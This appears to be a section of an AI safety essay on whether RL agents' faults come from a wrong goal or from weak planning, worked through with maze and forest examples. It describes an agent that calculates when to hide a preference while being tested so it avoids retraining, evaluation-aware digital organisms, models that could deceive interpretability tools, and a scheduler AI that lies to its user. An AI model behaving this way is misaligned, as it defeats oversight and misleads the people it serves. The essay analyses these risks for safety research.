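Shah and colleagues' agent, which they tested with a partner among coloured spheres, failed in both ways. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When its partner went the wrong way, it followed skilfully and scored well below zero, while an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

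Competence matters most when harm takes many steps to reach. Suppose an agent has four possible moves at each step, and only one sequence of ten moves leads to a harmful position. An agent that moves at random will follow that sequence about once in a million attempts, while a good planner whose goal is that position will follow it every time. If a single wrong move does the damage, the random agent makes it one time in four, so the risk is serious even though the harm is accidental.

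The worst result in the keys-and-chests maze is that every chest stays closed, and an agent stuck against a wall does no better. The argument applies only if harm can build up, as it does in the three-state example by Marklund and colleagues. There, an agent that planned well for the wrong reward lost 1 on every step, while one that never left the starting state lost nothing.

An agent also isn't clearly safe even if its mistake is a planning error. The corridor agent that overrated keys walked straight to the useless key, just as an agent that wanted keys would. An agent that misjudges keys can therefore do as much harm now as one that wants them, though it may do less once its planning improves.

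### When better planning comes too late

Damage an agent does before it improves may be permanent. In Tree Gridworld, the agent that Shah and colleagues trained cut down almost all its trees before it learned restraint. It could recover only because trees still grew on bare ground, though very slowly. By the end, it almost entirely ignored trees until at least seven were standing.

Shah and colleagues class the tree-chopping agent's error as goal misgeneralization, because an agent that wanted to chop as fast as possible would have done well until the trees ran out. It could also be a planning error by an agent that wanted the most long-run reward but hadn't learned how few trees grow back on bare ground. The agent would have cleared the forest under either description. Further learning ended the problem, so we can't tell from the experiment what deeper search would have done.

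A simpler forest example can isolate the effect of search. Suppose there are ten trees, and at each step the agent fells either one tree or all ten. A single felled tree grows back by the next step, but a cleared forest never does. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it fells, and it plans with no discount and no value estimate.

At search depth 1, the agent compares a reward of 1 for felling one tree with 10 for clearing the forest, and clears the forest. At depth 2, it finds that felling one tree now and ten at the next step brings 11, while clearing the forest now brings only 10, so it fells one tree. It makes the same comparison at every later step and never clears the forest. After 100 steps it has earned 100, while the depth-1 agent has earned 10. Raising the depth from 1 to 2 saves the forest only if a developer does it before the first step, because the depth-1 agent clears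 the forest on that step.

The depth-2 agent also needs a correct world model. If the model predicts that a cleared forest grows back at once, the agent expects 20 from clearing it twice, so it cuts down every tree. Searching deeper only adds another predicted harvest that won't happen. The agent could discover its mistake by clearing the forest, but by then it would be too late to save it.

Better planning also only brings an agent closer to its own goal. Shah and colleagues distinguish between what designers wish for, the objective they build into training, and the objective that best describes the system's behaviour. If an agent's error comes from poor planning, better planning brings it closer to the objective built into training, which may still differ from what the designers wished for. The agent may also reach that objective by means they dislike. Langosco and colleagues mention a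 system that is trained to make accurate predictions and then makes them come true. This system has the right objective, and better planning would make the behaviour more likely.

### When a weak wish for keys starts to matter

Even if an agent has keys as a terminal goal, that doesn't always lead to harm. With a full search, the corridor agent with a bonus of 0.2 per key still went straight to the chest, so a developer might conclude that she can ignore such a weak preference.

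The agent's bonus for keys can start to affect its behavior if the agent gets faster. Suppose it moves two cells per step, so the chest is two steps away and the spare key is one. Going straight to the chest is worth 0.810. Fetching the key first is worth 0.836, with 0.180 from the key and 0.656 from the chest. The agent therefore takes the detour, although neither its bonus nor its planning has changed. An agent that values only chests still goes straight to the chest.

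Patience has a larger effect. At a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor agent chased spare keys only if the bonus was above 0.081, even when the row of keys was endless. At 0.999, a bonus of about 0.001 was enough to make it go left forever and never open the chest. An agent trained to value distant rewards is therefore far more sensitive to a slight preference for keys.

The possible loss also grows with the number of spare keys. With a bonus of 0.05 per key, the agent could lose at most 0.35 of a chest's reward if there are seven spare keys, but up to 50 chests' worth if there are 1,000.

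A preference for keys can also matter less as an agent improves. Suppose an agent has an unlimited supply of chests, opens one every five steps, and values a key as much as a chest. A four-step detour for a key is worthwhile, because the agent would otherwise open only 0.8 of a chest in that time. If it learns to find and open a chest every step, the same detour means giving up four chests, so the agent ignores the key. A weak preference is most likely to cause trouble when a capable agent has nothing better to do, as was nearly true of the maze agent in mazes with few chests.

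Abilities other than planning can make a wrong goal more harmful. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that schedules Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she liked meeting friends in restaurants, so booking restaurants pleased her. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, the system tries to talk her into a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. A system that wanted to please Alice but had wrongly guessed her preference would have arranged the call as soon as she asked. The system's skill at persuasion is what makes its goal harmful here, because Alice would have overruled a less articulate system with the same goal.

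### Whether subgoals are friendlier than goals

An agent that pursues keys only as a means to chests has a reason to avoid getting keys in ways that hurt its chances of opening chests. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) build a proposal for safer AI on this idea in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*.

They begin with someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake, and who doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if the baker first has to buy cocoa, melting the oven or breaking the eggs would matter, because the cake still needs a working oven and usable eggs. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, so it comes with unstated limits on what the baker may damage while getting it.

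Their next example is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what later customers will order, so it makes sense not to waste anything a dish might need. Other chefs work there too, so the chef should also put the eggs back where the others can find them. Wentworth and Lorell think this behavior resembles corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. They suggest building agents with no terminal goal, which would avoid interfering with the resources and subgoals that most agents share. They propose ways to study this but report no experiment.

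The corridor shows how much the limits depend on good planning. Suppose a door closes behind the agent when it picks up the spare key, so that it can never reach the chest. The agent that overrates keys still scores the detour at 0.709 at search depth 5 because its estimate counts keys whether or not a chest is within reach, so it takes the key and loses the chest. The agent with a bonus of 0.5 values chests as well as keys. For this agent, a full search values the key alone at 0.405 and the chest at 0.656, so it leaves the key.

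Here the agent that wants only chests destroys its chance of opening one, unlike the agent that also wants keys. The limits that Wentworth and Lorell describe apply to a subgoal only as far as the planner works out what else the subgoal affects. From depth 6 on, the agent that overrates keys goes straight to the chest, and the limits apply again. Their argument therefore supports leaving a planning error to correct itself, but it offers little protection while the agent still plans badly.

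In several replies to the essay, commenters questioned whether the limits would protect anyone outside the agent's own project. One critic pointed out that the chefs cooperate because they all work towards the same end, and predicted that an agent without a terminal goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. A defender answered that the agent would do this only if doing so didn't interfere with the subgoals of agents with many different aims. The critic found this helpful but still expected fixed limits to be either easy to get around or so strict that the agent could do nothing.

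Another reply is that subgoals may seem safer only because a larger goal usually produces several of them, and none is important enough to override the rest. This balance fails in over-pursuit. When one chest is left and the agent greatly overrates keys, no other subgoal is strong enough to stop it from pursuing them. A further objection is that an agent with opponents gains by damaging their plans, so its subgoals no longer give it a reason to be considerate.

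*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) groups the proposal with attempts to make AI systems limit their impact on the world. It argues that such limits can't distinguish good advice from manipulation, because both can change what a person wants. Alice's scheduler could change her mind about restaurants with a true claim or a false one, and a rule against large effects would treat both the same way.

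### Good behaviour from an agent that expects correction

So far, an agent that wants keys has collected them whenever the detour was worthwhile. A more capable agent might also consider what its developer will do when she sees it collecting them.

Ngo and colleagues describe policies that use knowledge about themselves and their situation, such as which behaviour their supervisors are looking for. Such a policy could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in its training only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo and colleagues see a precursor in a 2001 experiment by Wilke and colleagues with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The organisms came to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards. Selection produced this without any planning by the organisms.

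A planner could arrive at the same behaviour by calculation. The agent with a bonus of 0.5 gets 0.835 by its own reward if it fetches the spare key and 0.656 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.179. Suppose it predicts that it will go through ten more mazes that nobody checks. If its developer sees it fetch the key now, she may retrain it to go straight to the chest, reducing its reward by 0.179 in each of those mazes. It does better to leave the key this time if it estimates the chance of retraining at more than one in ten.

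A planner that searches only to the end of the current maze takes the key whether or not anybody is watching, while one that considers the later mazes leaves it. The developer would see the surplus disappear as planning improved, as the planning-error explanation predicts.

This makes good behaviour from a strong planner weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a weak one. As an illustration, suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that her agent wants only chests or also wants keys. She runs one test and sees no surplus keys. The table uses invented probabilities for that result:

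| Planner | If it wants only chests | If it also wants keys | Chance that it wants only chests, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83% |
| Strong, and expects correction | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% |

The weak planner makes planning errors, so it passes less often even when it wants only chests, but she learns more from a pass when it does. The strong planner nearly always passes, so she learns almost nothing from its passes. If a strong planner collects surplus keys while she watches, that is still good evidence of a fault, since an agent hiding a wish for keys would have left them.

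Concealment becomes a problem only if an agent can tell that it is being tested, cares about what happens after the test, and knows that its developer would change it. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained met none of these conditions. It had no memory, and its input was a picture of a maze. Nothing in the keys-and-chests experiments suggests concealment.

Language models are closer to meeting these conditions. Ngo and colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of a set of questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. They also say that the models of that time didn't reliably apply what they knew. Answering questions about training is also much easier than planning around it. Shah and colleagues describe a deceptive system only as a thought experiment. They assume that it has a wrong goal and knows it may be shut down for acting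 badly, and point out that it would behave exactly like a well-meaning system during training.

Correcting the agent can make the problem worse. If the developer penalises surplus keys whenever she finds them, Ngo and colleagues would expect it to become hard to tell whether the agent behaves better or has learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. She should therefore keep some test mazes out of training. If the agent were built from separate parts, she could avoid the problem by inspecting its reward function. For a trained network, Shah and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal computation, to select models that behave well for good reasons. They warn that a model might learn to deceive these tools too.

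### Choosing before the diagnosis is settled

A developer who can't tell which explanation is true can still compare what her options would cost if she guessed wrong. She can wait for better planning, add key-rich mazes to the training, or test the agent at several strengths of planning before deciding:

| Response | If the agent misjudges keys | If the agent wants keys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for better planning | Surplus keys in the meantime, and any damage that cannot be undone | The agent gets better at pursuing keys, and may get harder to correct |
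| Vary the training | Extra training that better planning might have made unnecessary | Little, if the new mazes make the wish costly enough for training to remove it |
| Test at several strengths | Time and computation | False reassurance if the wish is weak or the agent hides it |

How bad the worst case is may matter more than the diagnosis. Suppose varying the training costs 5 units and works under either explanation. Waiting costs 1 unit if the agent misjudges keys, and L units if it wants them. If p is the probability that it wants keys, waiting costs 1 + (L − 1)·p on average. The developer should vary the training if that is more than 5:

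| Cost of waiting if the agent wants keys (L) | Vary the training if p is above |
|---|---|
| 3 | never |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.04 |

In a maze where an agent could lose at most three chests, an overseer can wait whichever explanation is true. If a wrong goal could do a hundred times as much harm as a temporary planning error, she should act even if she thinks the planning error is much more likely. An experiment to find the cause is most useful between these extremes, where knowing the cause would change her decision.

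The calculation assumes that varied training works. The maze results are good evidence for this, since enough key-rich mazes in training ended the over-collecting, and the remedy doesn't depend on the cause. But a little variation may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze, and also tried placing the cheese at random within a region around that corner. As the region grew, the agent did better in fully random mazes, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

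The developer also has to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed during training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major world war, and that it is hard to anticipate which of them will matter. A developer who has seen surplus keys can add mazes with many keys. In situations she hasn't thought of, she depends on the agent having the right goal, so it matters again which explanation of the error is correct.

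Shah and colleagues also discuss keeping several models that all fit the training data and asking a person whenever they disagree. If one model heads for the spare key and another for the chest, the agent stops and asks. This doesn't require diagnosing the cause of the error, but requiring the models to be unanimous could make the agent too cautious to be useful. It also depends on the models making different mistakes. Langosco and colleagues report that agents in their experiments misbehaved consistently across training runs that started from different random numbers. Several keys-and-chests agents trained in the same mazes would therefore probably all go for the spare key, so their disagreement would not trigger a request for help.

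If the developer chooses to test at several strengths, she should start with the weakest planner, because it can do the least harm if it turns out to value keys and is the least able to hide this. But a weak planner may miss a detour that its goal favors, as the agent with the 0.5 bonus did at depths 4 to 7, so she still has to test the stronger versions. She should test those where they can't do lasting damage, since she hasn't yet ruled out that they have the wrong goal.
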